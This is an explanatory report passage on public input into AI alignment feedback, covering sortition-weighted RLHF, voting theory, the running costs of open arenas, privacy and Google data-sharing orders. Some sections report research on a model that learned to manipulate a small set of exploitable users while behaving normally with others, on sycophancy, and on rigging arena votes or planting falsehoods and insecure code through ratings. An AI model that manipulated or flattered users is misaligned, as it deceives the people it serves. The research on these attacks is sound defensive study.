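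AI models may under-represent minority views when they summarise public opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten public questions, had 18 models summarise them, and found that the summaries tended to do this. The result depends on an automated judge whose scores correlate only moderately with people's (about 0.48), though it did much better than the general-purpose models tested alongside it.

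OpenAI's internal reviewers then considered the proposals. Some proposals clarified ambiguously worded rules, and others would have changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others to work it had already planned, and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI says changes are less likely to succeed when they affect rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. The reviewers also considered risks that participants hadn't judged, such as whether more permissive rules could allow mass manipulation.

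Those are serious reasons, but OpenAI designed the task that left them out. It notes, for example, that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. They might have answered differently if OpenAI had asked them to weigh these risks. OpenAI also didn't check with them that the final proposals matched what they meant. On the scale of Ovadya and colleagues, this is level 1, where the public only informs the decision. OpenAI did publish the participants' responses, so outsiders can look for disagreements that it overlooked.

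Neither consultation bound the company that ran it, and there is no clear public evidence that either company had repeated its exercise or made it binding by late 2026. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for steps towards more participation in Anthropic's method and found only the original consultation with Americans. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in "public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment", but that doesn't commit it to following what people say.

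### Correcting an unrepresentative pool

A developer with an unbalanced pool of raters can still use it. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) draw a panel from the pool by sortition, the kind of representative lottery that many citizens' assemblies use.

The panel was drawn from 1,394 PRISM participants, with quotas to match American adults by ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The panel's share in each category had to be within a tenth of the national share, so a group that makes up 20% of adults had to fill between 18% and 22% of the places. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members. Many panels of that size met them, so a lottery chose one. The lottery made the smallest chance any participant had of being selected as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on,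 so that people from scarce groups weren't shut out.

The researchers used the lottery in two ways. The Hard Panel method draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. The Soft Panel method keeps everyone but weights each person by their chance of selection:

L_soft = (1/k) Σ π_i L_i

Here k is the size of the panel, π_i is person i's chance of being on it, and L_i is the average training penalty on that person's comparisons. Because L_i is an average, someone who made 100 comparisons counts no more than someone who made ten.

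Suppose a pool contains eight people from group X and two from group Y, but the population is half X and half Y. A panel of four needs two from each group, so each member of X has a 25% chance of selection and each member of Y a 100% chance. Weighting people by these chances gives each group a total weight of 2 (8 × 0.25 and 2 × 1). If 80% of X and 30% of Y prefer the brisk career answer, support for that answer falls from 70% in the raw pool to 55% after weighting. But two people now represent half the population, so any unusual preferences they have count heavily.

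The researchers trained small Llama models on the comparisons and tested them against the 75 principles that Americans had written for Anthropic. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. They compared five versions of each model: one without this training, one trained on all the PRISM comparisons, one on PRISM's own American sample, and the two panel versions. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

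| Comparison | How often the first model won |
|---|---|
| Soft Panel against all PRISM participants | 52.0% |
| Hard Panel against all PRISM participants | 61.8% |
| Hard Panel against PRISM's American sample | 57.6% |

The order was the same for the two smaller models. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback brings a model closer to the values of a representative public.

The Hard Panel's large lead is puzzling because the researchers prove that the Soft Panel's training objective equals the average of the Hard Panel's over all the panels the lottery could draw. If matching the population explained the whole improvement, the Soft Panel should have shared most of it, but it won only 52% of the time. The Hard Panel may have been a lucky draw, or it may have benefited from more repetition in training. It had only 5,737 comparisons, against 57,750 in the full set, and every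 model got the same number of training steps, so each of its comparisons came up about 20 times on average instead of twice. When the researchers retrained it with fewer steps, it still came first, but each comparison still came up about 12 times. Training another model on 145 people chosen purely at random would show how much of the lead comes from the quotas.

Only 56 of the panel's 145 members came from the United States. The others had the right age, religion or education but lived in Britain or elsewhere, and a British Protestant may want different things from a chatbot than an American one. Sana and colleagues warn that quotas are "imperfect proxies for values" and can miss viewpoints that don't follow demographic lines. In PRISM, people with similar backgrounds often disagreed, which supports this warning. Quotas are probably still better than an accidental sample, but the 52% result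 suggests that the benefit is modest.

### Why no way of combining rankings is perfect

Even a perfectly representative panel would have to combine its members' different preferences into one result. Social choice theory studies how to do this, and one of its main findings is that every method has a serious flaw.

Add a third answer to the career prompt. A is the brisk list, B suggests seeing a doctor, and C asks what has changed at work before offering ideas. Three equally large groups rank them as follows:

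| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Z | C | A | B |

Two out of three groups prefer answer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever answer the developer picks, two thirds of people would prefer the same alternative.

A better voting rule can't fix this. Suppose we want a rule that treats all groups and all answers alike, puts A above B if everyone prefers A, and decides between any two answers only by how people rank those two. Each pair here has a two-to-one split, so the rule has to treat all three pairs the same way. If the majority wins each time, A is above B, B is above C, and C is above A, which isn't a ranking. If the minority wins each time, the result is the same cycle in reverse.

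The only option left is to call every two-to-one split a tie. But suppose group Y changes its ranking to A, B, C. Everyone now prefers A to B, so A must be above B. The groups are still split two to one between A and C, and between B and C, so both pairs are ties. If A and B are each level with C, they must be level with each other. This contradicts A being above B, so no rule can meet all the conditions. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a stronger result in 1951, which replaces equal treatment for everyone with the weaker condition that no single person dictates the outcome.

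Different rules violate different conditions, and the choice of rule can decide who wins. Suppose everyone keeps their original rankings, but the groups now make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population.

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Counts first choices only | A |
| Borda | Gives two points for first place and one for second | B |
| Copeland | Counts each answer's head-to-head wins minus its losses | Three-way tie |
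| Kemeny–Young | Finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences between pairs | A |

Under Borda, for every 100 people, B gets 110 points, A gets 105 and C gets 85. If C, the least popular answer, is removed, A beats B by 65 to 35, even though nobody has changed their mind. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same weakness. If raters compared every pair equally often, a reward model would score B highest with C in the set and A highest without it. Whoever chooses which answers raters see can therefore affect which one wins, even by adding an answer that loses.

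Sana and colleagues used six such rules to combine GPT-5.2's verdicts on their finished models, and got the same ranking each time. But during training, they combined people's preferences only by averaging.

Social choice theory suggests how to choose a rule, though it doesn't identify a best one. A developer should decide which condition it is willing to give up, and why, before it sees the votes. Otherwise it can pick whichever rule gives the result it wanted. It should also keep each person's judgements separate, ideally with several people judging the same answers, because once it averages them into one score, nobody can tell circular preferences from indifference. Kirk and colleagues likewise recommend being open about individual disagreements before deciding how to combine people's judgements.

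A different kind of question can avoid circles. Anthropic's participants voted on each statement separately instead of ranking them, so no circle could arise, but conflicting principles could all pass, which left the model to resolve the conflicts. Sliders like PRISM's also record how strongly people feel, but one person's 80 may express the same strength of feeling as another's 60.

People may also change their minds after hearing one another's reasons. Huang and colleagues contrast social choice theory with deliberative theory, whose proponents prefer discussion in citizens' juries and assemblies to counting fixed preferences. Discussion might persuade group Z that the doctor's visit matters more than they had thought, which would break the circle. However, participants in PRISM and in OpenAI's exercise worked alone when they judged answers, and people on Polis could vote on one another's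 statements but not argue about them.

Finally, a developer can avoid choosing one answer for everyone. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM's data to test fine-tuning for individual users, and says few other datasets have the details this requires. OpenAI says its future work could define several default behaviours that reflect different perspectives. With three defaults, groups X, Y and Z could each have the career advice they like best. Somebody would still have to decide which groups get their own default.

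## What makes open feedback channels hard to run?

By February 2026, visitors to compar:IA, the French government's arena, had made about 250,000 judgements for free. The organisers still had to pay for the models' answers, attract new visitors, keep private details out of the published data and respect the terms of the companies whose models they used. Anyone running an open channel faces these problems, as well as careless or dishonest votes.

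### Paying for answers and finding people to judge them

Someone has to pay for both models' answers to every prompt in an arena. compar:IA first ran on free credits from Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the cloud companies Scaleway and OVH. These were enough for a prototype, but Termignon and colleagues wanted predictable costs and independence from donated credits. compar:IA now pays for the answers itself, based on how much text the models process.

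Visitors are harder to attract. More than 300,000 people had visited compar:IA by February 2026, and they left fewer than one judgement each on average. OpenAssistant's volunteers gave about 34 quality ratings each, but that project stopped collecting data in 2023. An arena constantly needs new visitors if most of them vote once or not at all. compar:IA offers no pay, rankings or badges, and finds many of its visitors through schools, talks and a workshop called *Les Duels de l'IA*, in which groups discuss models' answers. More than 1,400 people have signed up as possible facilitators. This outreach takes staff time and affects who votes.

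How much would 100,000 comparisons cost? Prices vary widely, so the answer depends on the assumptions:

- Each prompt uses 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) across both models, at an average of $5 per million tokens, or one cent per prompt.
- Paid raters earn $30 an hour and take five minutes per comparison. A second rater checks 10% of the comparisons.
- The data vendor passes on 65% of what it charges, in line with reports about Mercor. Two employees spend six months writing instructions and checking the results.
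- Volunteers send 2.4 prompts for every judgement and take 6.4 months to make 100,000 of them, as at compar:IA. Six employees run the site during that time.
- Each employee costs $100,000 a year.

| Cost | Paid raters | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' pay | $275,000 | $0 |
| Vendor's share | $148,000 | $0 |
| Models' answers | $1,000 | $2,400 |
| Staff | $100,000 | $320,000 |
| Hosting and outreach | $0 | $50,000 |
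| Total | $524,000 | $372,400 |
| Per comparison | $5.24 | $3.72 |

Volunteers are cheaper, but not by much, because most of the money saved on raters goes to staff. Both totals depend on the assumptions. The cost of paid raters rises to about $947,000 if each comparison takes ten minutes, and the cost of the volunteer site falls to about $212,000 if three people can run it. If twice as many people visited the volunteer site, the same team could collect 200,000 comparisons in the same time for about $1.87 each, while a vendor would charge for every additional one.

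The models' answers cost very little in either case, but only because they are short. Developers increasingly want feedback on long tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Suppose each attempt uses a million tokens and an expert needs an hour to compare two attempts. At $90 an hour, the top rate Meta paid for its Community Alignment data, each comparison costs about $100, and 100,000 comparisons cost $10 million before the vendor takes its share. Volunteers could save most of that money, but few casual visitors would spend an hour checking a stranger's spreadsheet, and most couldn't tell whether it was right.

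People are reluctant to enter some professional work on a public site, so Termignon and colleagues suggest separate arenas for fields such as public administration, with selected participants, explicit consent and stricter access. These would probably produce better feedback on specialist work, but the organisers would have to recruit the experts, and the arenas would no longer be open to everyone.

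### Careless votes, attractive answers and old data

Some visitors vote without reading both answers. If they choose at random, they do limited damage. Suppose 70% of careful voters prefer answer A, the brisk career advice, but 30% of all voters click at random. A then gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 64% of the votes. It still wins, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 14, and the organisers need about twice as many votes to measure the preference as reliably. A popular arena can collect enough extra votes to make up for random voting.

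More votes don't help if the careless voters all make the same mistake, and they can make the organisers more certain of the wrong result. Suppose the 30% who vote carelessly always choose the longer answer, and B is longer. Although 70% of the people who read both answers prefer A, it gets only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the votes, so B wins.

An answer's speed can sway people, as can its length and style. compar:IA shows both answers together so that the faster model doesn't get a head start, but Termignon and colleagues think differences in speed may still affect users' attention. Lambert adds that the opening of an answer can have too much influence, and that users may think a model is less intelligent if it answers too quickly. He thinks a preference for length or formatting is easier to detect and correct in training than sycophancy, because people often don't think to mention sycophancy in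 the raters' instructions.

Having someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers might reduce sycophancy, since a stranger has less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at the writer. But the stranger also knows less about what the writer wanted, and the conversation can't continue until the stranger has judged. An arena could also ask people to explain their votes or include test questions with an obvious right answer, but every extra step would drive some volunteers away.

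A small number of easily swayed users can cause harm even when everyone else rates carefully. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a small Llama model trained on feedback in a setting where only 2% of users would reward manipulative answers. The model learned to recognise these users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving normally towards the others. The other users' ratings couldn't correct this because they were rating different answers. Developers that train on their own users' ratings face the same risk, and a test on typical users could easily miss the manipulation.

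Raters may also ask a chatbot which answer is better and submit its choice as their own. The buyer then pays human prices for AI feedback without knowing which model's values it reflects. It is unclear how common this is in preference data. People paid by the task have more reason to do it than arena visitors, who earn nothing and can vote with one click. Projects that ask volunteers to write whole answers, as OpenAssistant did, are probably at greater risk than arenas. Organisers can watch a sample of raters work, but honest raters may dislike being watched.

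Even careful judgements become less useful as models change, so developers prefer comparisons of their own model's recent answers. Lambert says these work better than popular datasets that mix answers from many models, but an arena produces that kind of mixed dataset. If compar:IA had divided its judgements evenly among its 104 models, each model would have appeared in only about 4,800.

Prompts stay useful longer than comparisons because a developer can have its newest model answer them again, although it then has to pay for new comparisons. Developers waste a lot of feedback too, often throwing out a large part of the first batches from a vendor. Lambert thinks they have probably spent millions of dollars on data that was never used in a final model. But developers can schedule a collection to fit a training run, while arena visitors vote whenever they like.

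### Rigged votes and planted falsehoods

An arena's rankings bring publicity, so developers and their fans have a motive to cheat. The main protection is that voters don't know which model wrote which answer, but it is weak because models have recognisable writing habits. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, showed that a simple program could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy.

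The researchers then simulated cheating on a copy of Chatbot Arena's past votes. Moving the fifth-place model to first took about 3,100 dishonest votes and, because a cheater can't choose which models appear, about 206,000 requests to the site. Moving the lowest-ranked model they considered up four places took only 381 votes, because fewer people had voted on it.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient way to rig the rankings. The Bradley–Terry formula connects all the models' scores, so a vote between two models can also affect the rank of a third. In simulations, adding a few hundred rigged votes to about 1.7 million past votes was enough to improve a model's rank. Both teams worked with copies of the data and told the arena's organisers about the problem in 2024. The organisers already had some protections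 and said they knew of no real attempts.

Arenas have several defences:

| Defence | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Login with an email address or phone number | A cheat needs many accounts | Some honest visitors leave or behave differently |
| A limit on requests per account | A cheat needs even more accounts | Keen volunteers reach the limit |
| A puzzle to prove the visitor is human | Each vote costs a cheat time or money | Everyone has to solve it |
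| Giving repeated prompts less weight | A cheat can't keep using the same questions | Common questions from honest people count for less |
| Looking for unusual voting patterns | The site can discard suspicious votes | Honest people with unusual tastes may look suspicious |

These defences can make cheating much more expensive. The Google and university researchers estimate that it would cost about $440 to manipulate an unprotected arena. If the site ignored repeated prompts, each request would cost about $2.20, so the 206,000 requests needed to reach first place would cost about $450,000. No defence stops someone who can afford to hire many real people to vote.

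Some defences could also damage the data as a record of preferences. Min and colleagues tried a filter that discards a vote if the losing model had been very likely to win. Even at the filter's strictest setting, their simulated cheats still gained six or seven places. The filter also removes honest votes. If one model beats another 75% of the time, it discards all the votes from the 25% who disagree, and the model appears to win every time. That may be tolerable for a ranking, but a dataset meant to show how people differ would lose the minority's preferences.

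Openness makes cheating easier. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, cheats who could study the full record of past votes gained five places on average, compared with three for those who saw only the published scores. An arena could make cheating harder by keeping its votes secret or publishing slightly inaccurate rankings, but the purpose of an open channel is to publish this information.

Dishonest ratings can also affect what a model says. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user, who can only write prompts and rate the answers, could plant false information in a model. They trained a small open model on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them chosen to support false claims about an invented animal. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false claim up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before training. Its general knowledge barely changed,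 so a standard ability test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

They also planted false financial news. The model chose the false answer 34% of the time without planted ratings and 73% of the time with 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of planted ratings mattered more than their share, probably because most ordinary ratings are about other subjects and don't contradict the false claim. A large developer therefore can't assume that millions of honest ratings will outweigh a few hundred dishonest ones.

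Multiple-choice questions make the danger look greater than it is in ordinary use. When the researchers asked open questions, the model gave its original answers, even with up to 2,000 planted ratings. In a preliminary test with 5,000 planted ratings out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant, and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions with only 200 planted ratings. The researchers say a second common training method produced comparable effects, but they report only 11% on the multiple-choice questions. They also couldn't test commercial developers' safeguards.

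A developer can limit how many ratings it uses from one account, look for groups of ratings that support the same unusual claim, and test a model for new errors before release. An open project can do the same, and outsiders can help it search the published data for planted examples. However, an open project has trouble limiting ratings per person if it doesn't know who the raters are.

compar:IA has only short-term session identifiers, so someone who returns the next day looks like a new visitor. A login would make cheating harder, but suppose it drove away half the visitors. If the site's costs stayed the same, each comparison in the volunteer estimate would cost $7.45 instead of $3.72. The people who remained might also ask different questions, for instance about their homework but not their health. And the organisers would have to store and protect email addresses or phone numbers that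 they currently don't collect.

Termignon and colleagues may add optional accounts to the site. They could then mark account holders' votes in the published data, and developers could decide how much to trust the other votes. But account holders would probably be the most enthusiastic visitors, so giving their votes more weight would make the sample less representative.

### What chats reveal

Several hundred questions from the same person will probably reveal who asked them, even if a single question about a career would not. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a dataset of ChatGPT histories that 300 people donated to researchers. It contains 138,000 conversations from about three years, an average of 460 per person. The researchers explained the risks, obtained explicit consent and left out each person's profile file, but they warn that the conversations may still reveal who the participants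 are. Chats can also expose other people, and participants can't consent for them. For example, a user might ask how to help a friend with depression.

Developers also have this problem. King and colleagues found that of the six developers they studied, only Microsoft said in its policies that it tries to remove some personal data from chats. But developers normally keep users' chats on their own servers and can still delete personal data later, whereas anyone may have a copy of a chat that a public channel has published.

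The participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* got their chat histories by using their right to request a copy of the data a company holds about them. That right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which also imposes duties on anyone who collects chats. The GDPR covers information about any identifiable person, so removing a name isn't enough if other details identify the person. An organiser that relies on consent must ensure that it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Contributors can later withdraw consent and can often have their data erased. Health information has stronger protection and usually requires explicit consent or another special justification.

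Anonymity makes some of these duties easier and others harder. compar:IA has no names or email addresses to lose, but it can't look up all the chats of a visitor who changes her mind, so she would have to identify them herself. It also has a public form for reporting personal data that its filter missed.

The best protection depends on what the organisers are willing to give up. A woman might ask for career advice and mention her depression and her employer.

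#### Deleting the conversation

The organisers can remove the whole conversation, as compar:IA does when its filter finds personal data. This is simple and protects details that a program might not recognise as identifying on their own. But it also removes the user's vote. Chats about illness or trouble at work are probably more likely than most to contain personal details, so the published data may lose many of the conversations in which good advice matters most.

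Filters also miss some personal data. Suppose a filter removes 20,000 conversations from a collection of 400,000. If all 20,000 contain personal data and the filter catches 95% of such conversations, about 1,050 with personal data remain in the collection.

#### Masking the details

A program can replace the employer's name with a word such as "company", much as ShareLM's server removes names and addresses from donated chats. This keeps her vote usable, and the advice still makes sense. However, if the woman also mentions that she is the only vet in a small town, her neighbours won't need her employer's name to identify her. Masking can also make a comparison misleading, because if she preferred one answer for taking account of her employer's sick-pay rules, a reader of the masked chat can't see why.

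#### Restricting access

The organisers can publish a filtered version and let only approved people see the rest. compar:IA restricts its unfiltered data this way, for research only. Researchers can study serious conversations without exposing them to everyone, and the organisers know whom to contact if a contributor wants something deleted. But somebody has to assess the requests, and an approved researcher can still leak the data. A small company that wants to train a model may get no access, although open channels are partly meant to help small developers.

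#### Asking an assembly

These methods protect contributors, but they don't settle whether people would agree to a new use of their chats. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose letting a representative group decide this for everyone affected. A company or regulator would submit a request to use data for a particular purpose. A neutral body, such as a data protection authority, would invite a random sample of people and choose a panel by lottery. The panel would hear from the company and independent experts, discuss the request, then agree, refuse or set conditions, such as a limit on how long the company may keep the data. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support.

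They illustrate the idea with an invented start-up that wants to buy photos from online platforms to train an image generator. Many of the uploaders had agreed to "sharing data with third parties" before such generators existed, and some of the other people in the photos never had an account. In the example, the panel refuses. The example explains how an assembly might work, but nobody has yet tested the proposal, so we don't know how a real one would decide.

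An assembly could help when the people running an anonymous channel want to use old chats for a new purpose but can't contact those who wrote them. Its members would also have time to learn what training involves, which few people do before ticking a consent box.

An assembly's cost depends on its size and length. Citizens' assemblies on difficult political questions often have about 100 members who meet for around 20 days. At $150 per person per day, their pay alone would come to $300,000, nearly as much as the entire volunteer estimate. A council of 15 people meeting for two days would cost $4,500 in pay, but a group that small can't include many kinds of contributors. To limit the number of assemblies, Kyi and colleagues recommend holding one for each purpose rather than one for each company.

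The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the GDPR, which treats consent as an individual's choice. An assembly probably can't agree to the use of someone's health data on her behalf. Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that an assembly may not meet the requirement for specific consent. They suggest that it could instead recommend a default that each person could change, or that its decisions could be included in an industry code of conduct under the GDPR. Lawmakers could also make an assembly's decision a new legal ground for using data. That would take years, and people who disagreed with the assembly would lose some control unless they could still opt out.

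Kyi and colleagues want a neutral body to run an assembly because companies would have a motive to influence it. Companies would have the same motive to influence an open channel, so an organiser that needs more data for its next release shouldn't choose the experts.

### Answers that nobody may train on

Because some companies forbid training on their models' answers, developers can probably use only about half of compar:IA's comparisons, or fewer, to train a reward model. ShareLM gives each conversation the most permissive licence the companies' terms allow, according to Don-Yehiya and colleagues. This lets the project publish as much as possible, but developers have to sort the conversations by licence before training on them.

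A comparison is usable for training only if neither model is restricted. If a site pairs models at random and a share u of them is unrestricted, about u² of the comparisons are usable, so restricting even a few more models can rule out many comparisons. At compar:IA, about 52% of comparisons are usable if only the 29 proprietary models are restricted, but this would fall to 28% if the terms of 20 more models also forbade training.

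This changes the earlier cost estimate. If 5% of the volunteers' comparisons are removed because they contain personal data and 52% of the rest are usable, 100,000 comparisons yield 49,400 for training. Each usable comparison then costs about $7.54, compared with $5.24 for paid raters if the buyer chose models without restrictions. The volunteer site may therefore not be a cheaper source of training data, though it also informs the public and produces data for research and evaluation.

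The organisers could show only models that permit training, but the site might lose visitors, because many people visit arenas to try well-known proprietary models for free. A less drastic option is to pair unrestricted models with one another and proprietary models with one another. If all 104 models still appeared equally often and only the proprietary ones were restricted, the usable share of comparisons would rise from 52% to 72%, and the cost would fall to about $5.44 per usable comparison. The site would still need some mixed pairs, because the Bradley–Terry formula can't place two groups of models on the same scale without comparisons between them.

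Developers can still use the restricted comparisons to study what people ask, or to test whether a judge model predicts the visitors' choices.

Paying raters avoids the problem of anonymous voters, but it can create another licensing problem. Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, an account from the early years of open RLHF, describes how Hugging Face bought human feedback it intended to publish. Because the company couldn't fully check working conditions elsewhere, it asked for raters in the United States, who cost more. Legal problems and negotiations with the vendors then delayed some releases and stopped others. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 shows that a buyer can publish paid feedback, but an organiser should get permission to publish in the contract before anyone starts rating.

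### Which problems do developers share?

Developers have no easy solution to style bias, ageing data or planted ratings. They also hold far more private conversations than any public channel, so a leak could do more damage. But a developer that collects feedback on its own model doesn't need another company's permission to train on the answers. Its users already come for the product, so it doesn't have to recruit them in schools. It can also use account histories to look for suspicious ratings and keep its detection methods secret.

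Open channels are harder to run mainly because they publish what they collect and usually depend on other people's models. Publishing makes privacy mistakes hard to undo and gives cheats more to study, while relying on other companies' models limits what anyone may do with the answers. A public organisation with its own openly licensed model could avoid the second problem, but it would still have to attract visitors who can already use ChatGPT for free.

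## Could law or collective bargaining open up feedback held by companies?

Public channels collect new judgements but don't open up the feedback that companies already hold. Governments could order companies to share it, or users and raters could bargain over it. The closest precedent is web search, where an American court and the European Commission have both ordered Google to give competitors data about its users' behaviour.

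Search engines learn mainly from implicit feedback. If a user clicks the first result, comes back after four seconds and then spends ten minutes on the third, Google can infer that the third was better. Google handles about 90% of the world's searches, so its competitors see far fewer of these reactions.

### The American order

In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in search and in search text advertising. Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia set out the remedies in the *Final Judgment* (2025), which he signed in December 2025. In his accompanying opinion, published by the US Department of Justice, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but thought an effective remedy had to include some data sharing.

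The order covers the user data behind two Google systems, Glue and RankEmbed. Glue draws on a huge log of queries, the results people saw, and what they did next, such as clicking or hovering. RankEmbed is a model that helps rank results. Mehta's remedies ruling of September 2025 says it was trained on search logs and on scores from human raters, so it somewhat resembles a reward model. Google probably doesn't have to share the raters' scores, because the judgment covers only data that a search engine collects automatically from users' devices.

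To qualify, a company must compete in search, search advertising or generative AI in the United States, or be a potential entrant. It must also have a plan to invest and compete in search or search advertising, meet security standards, accept regular audits and pose no risk to national security. A chatbot developer could meet these conditions, but a university that only wanted to study the data couldn't.

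Under the judgment, the Justice Department and the states that sued decide on the privacy safeguards, with advice from a committee of five experts. Google then has up to six months to build them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute worries that Mehta narrowed the plaintiffs' data-sharing proposals so much that they may not work.

In May 2026 Mehta refused to suspend the sharing during Google's appeal because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet point to concrete harm, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Google can ask again. The Justice Department and the states have also appealed and want the court to consider harsher remedies. The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026).

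### The European order

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts special duties on very large platforms, called gatekeepers. Under Article 6(11), a gatekeeper with a search engine must give competing search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms, after anonymising its users' personal data. Google has had this duty since March 2024.

Only one company licensed the search data that Google first offered its EU rivals, and it acquired just a small sample. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries from EU rivals* (2026) explains that Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This rule and a second threshold removed 90–100% of distinct queries, though only 30–40% of total search volume. The missing queries were the rare ones, which small search engines most need help with. The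 data was also four and a half months old on average, and a full quarter's worth cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million.

On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified that Google must share individual search records, including how long users looked at results and whether they hovered over them. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), Google must first remove account details and exact times, and drop queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms. Each user must belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Contracts are supposed to deal with the remaining risk. They require recipients to keep the data separate from their other data and forbid them from trying to identify anyone. Independent auditors check recipients before they get access and every year afterwards.

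The Commission decided that a chatbot that searches the web counts as a search engine, because its search component finds and ranks pages in the same way. Google had argued that chatbots aren't search engines. To get the data, a chatbot's developer needs at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU. It also needs two years of service there or, if it is newer, over €50 million in investment. The developer may not use the data to train general-purpose AI models. For example, OpenAI could use it to improve how ChatGPT finds web pages, but not how ChatGPT gives career advice.

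| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the duty | Remedy for an unlawful monopoly | Google's status as a gatekeeper |
| How often Google shares | At least twice | In daily batches, after at least seven days |
| Price | Marginal cost | Normally the added cost of sharing plus a limited return |
| Use by chatbots | Serving users through the chatbot | Improving the chatbot's search only |
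| Duration | Six years from February 2026 | Up to five years for each recipient |
| Next step | Appeal hearing in January 2027 | Sharing due in January 2027 unless a court suspends it |

Google appealed against the European decision in late September and asked the EU's General Court to suspend the data sharing, citing "serious harm to the privacy of European users", according to CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order to open up to AI*. Google said earlier that, under the Commission's draft rules, its security team needed less than two hours to link queries to named users. DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search company that competes with Google, considers the anonymisation sound, according to Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026).

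Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) notes that EU courts have so far declined to suspend the DMA's requirements. The law firm thinks Google's request may be stronger than the one that failed, because Google can't take the data back if it wins later. The court took about three months in similar cases, so it could rule around the end of 2026.

### How far the precedent applies to chatbots

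The economic argument also applies well to chatbots. In both search and chatbots, the company with the most users collects the most reactions, and its advantage is greatest on rare subjects. The Commission says that Google's search data helps its chatbots find web content better than ChatGPT or Claude can.

Privacy is much harder to protect in chats, because a filter that keeps most searches would delete most conversations. Suppose that 2% of words are rare enough to trigger deletion and that they occur independently. A five-word search would pass the filter 90% of the time (0.98⁵), but a 200-word conversation would pass less than 2% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰). The Commission's order avoids this problem in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, by requiring Google to share only the first query of a session. Users complain about answers in later messages, so this rule removes most of the feedback.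 The Commission left the sharing of data from Gemini, Google's main chatbot, to further talks.

A search click is also useful to any company that can index the same public web page, whereas a thumbs-down on a ChatGPT answer means little to a competitor that can't see the answer. But if OpenAI had to share the answers as well, competitors could train their own models on them (distillation). OpenAI would probably fight that even harder than Google has fought sharing clicks.

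Neither order has an obvious equivalent for chatbots. The American order followed a finding that Google had broken the law, and the DMA doesn't expressly list chatbots among the services it covers. But the Commission is also investigating whether Google abuses its dominance by training its AI on YouTube data while preventing competitors from doing the same. That case could bring some training data under ordinary competition law.

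Both orders share data between companies, so neither gives the public a say in what models learn. A less noticed part of the American judgment may be more useful for accountability. The expert committee can interview Google's staff and examine its source code and algorithms under a confidentiality agreement. A similar committee at OpenAI could have tested how much the thumbs signal contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy without publishing anyone's chats. (The committee's reports on Google are confidential too, so a version for AI would need permission to publish its conclusions.)

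### Taking one's own chats elsewhere

Users in the EU can get a copy of their own data through the GDPR's right of access, without waiting for a competition case. The donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* used this right. Users also have a right to data portability, which lets them move data they have given a company to another service in a machine-readable format. Portability applies when the company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract.

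The user provides a thumbs-down, so both rights should cover it if the company can link it to her. Regulators' guidance on portability covers data a company observes about a person's use of a service, but not what the company infers from it. So a user could expect to take her prompts and ratings, but not the score a reward model gave the answer. It is less clear whether she could take the answer, since the model wrote it in response to her, but a rating is useless for training without the answer it refers to. ChatGPT's export archive has included a separate file of message ratings, though other developers' exports may not.

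Even complete exports would contain few ratings. If each of the 138,000 conversations in *Bowling with ChatGPT* had five prompts, and users rated one answer in 10,000, the collection would contain about 69 ratings. It would contain many more complaints written in the conversations themselves.

Exporting also gives the recipient a copy while the developer keeps its own. The recipient may still be unable to train on the chatbot's answers, because the GDPR doesn't clearly override a developer's terms on using its outputs. The DMA gives users of gatekeepers' services a stronger right, which lets them transfer the data they provide or generate continuously and in real time. If the DMA covered a large chatbot, users could connect their accounts to a shared pool once instead of downloading an archive every few months.

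### Bargaining with data

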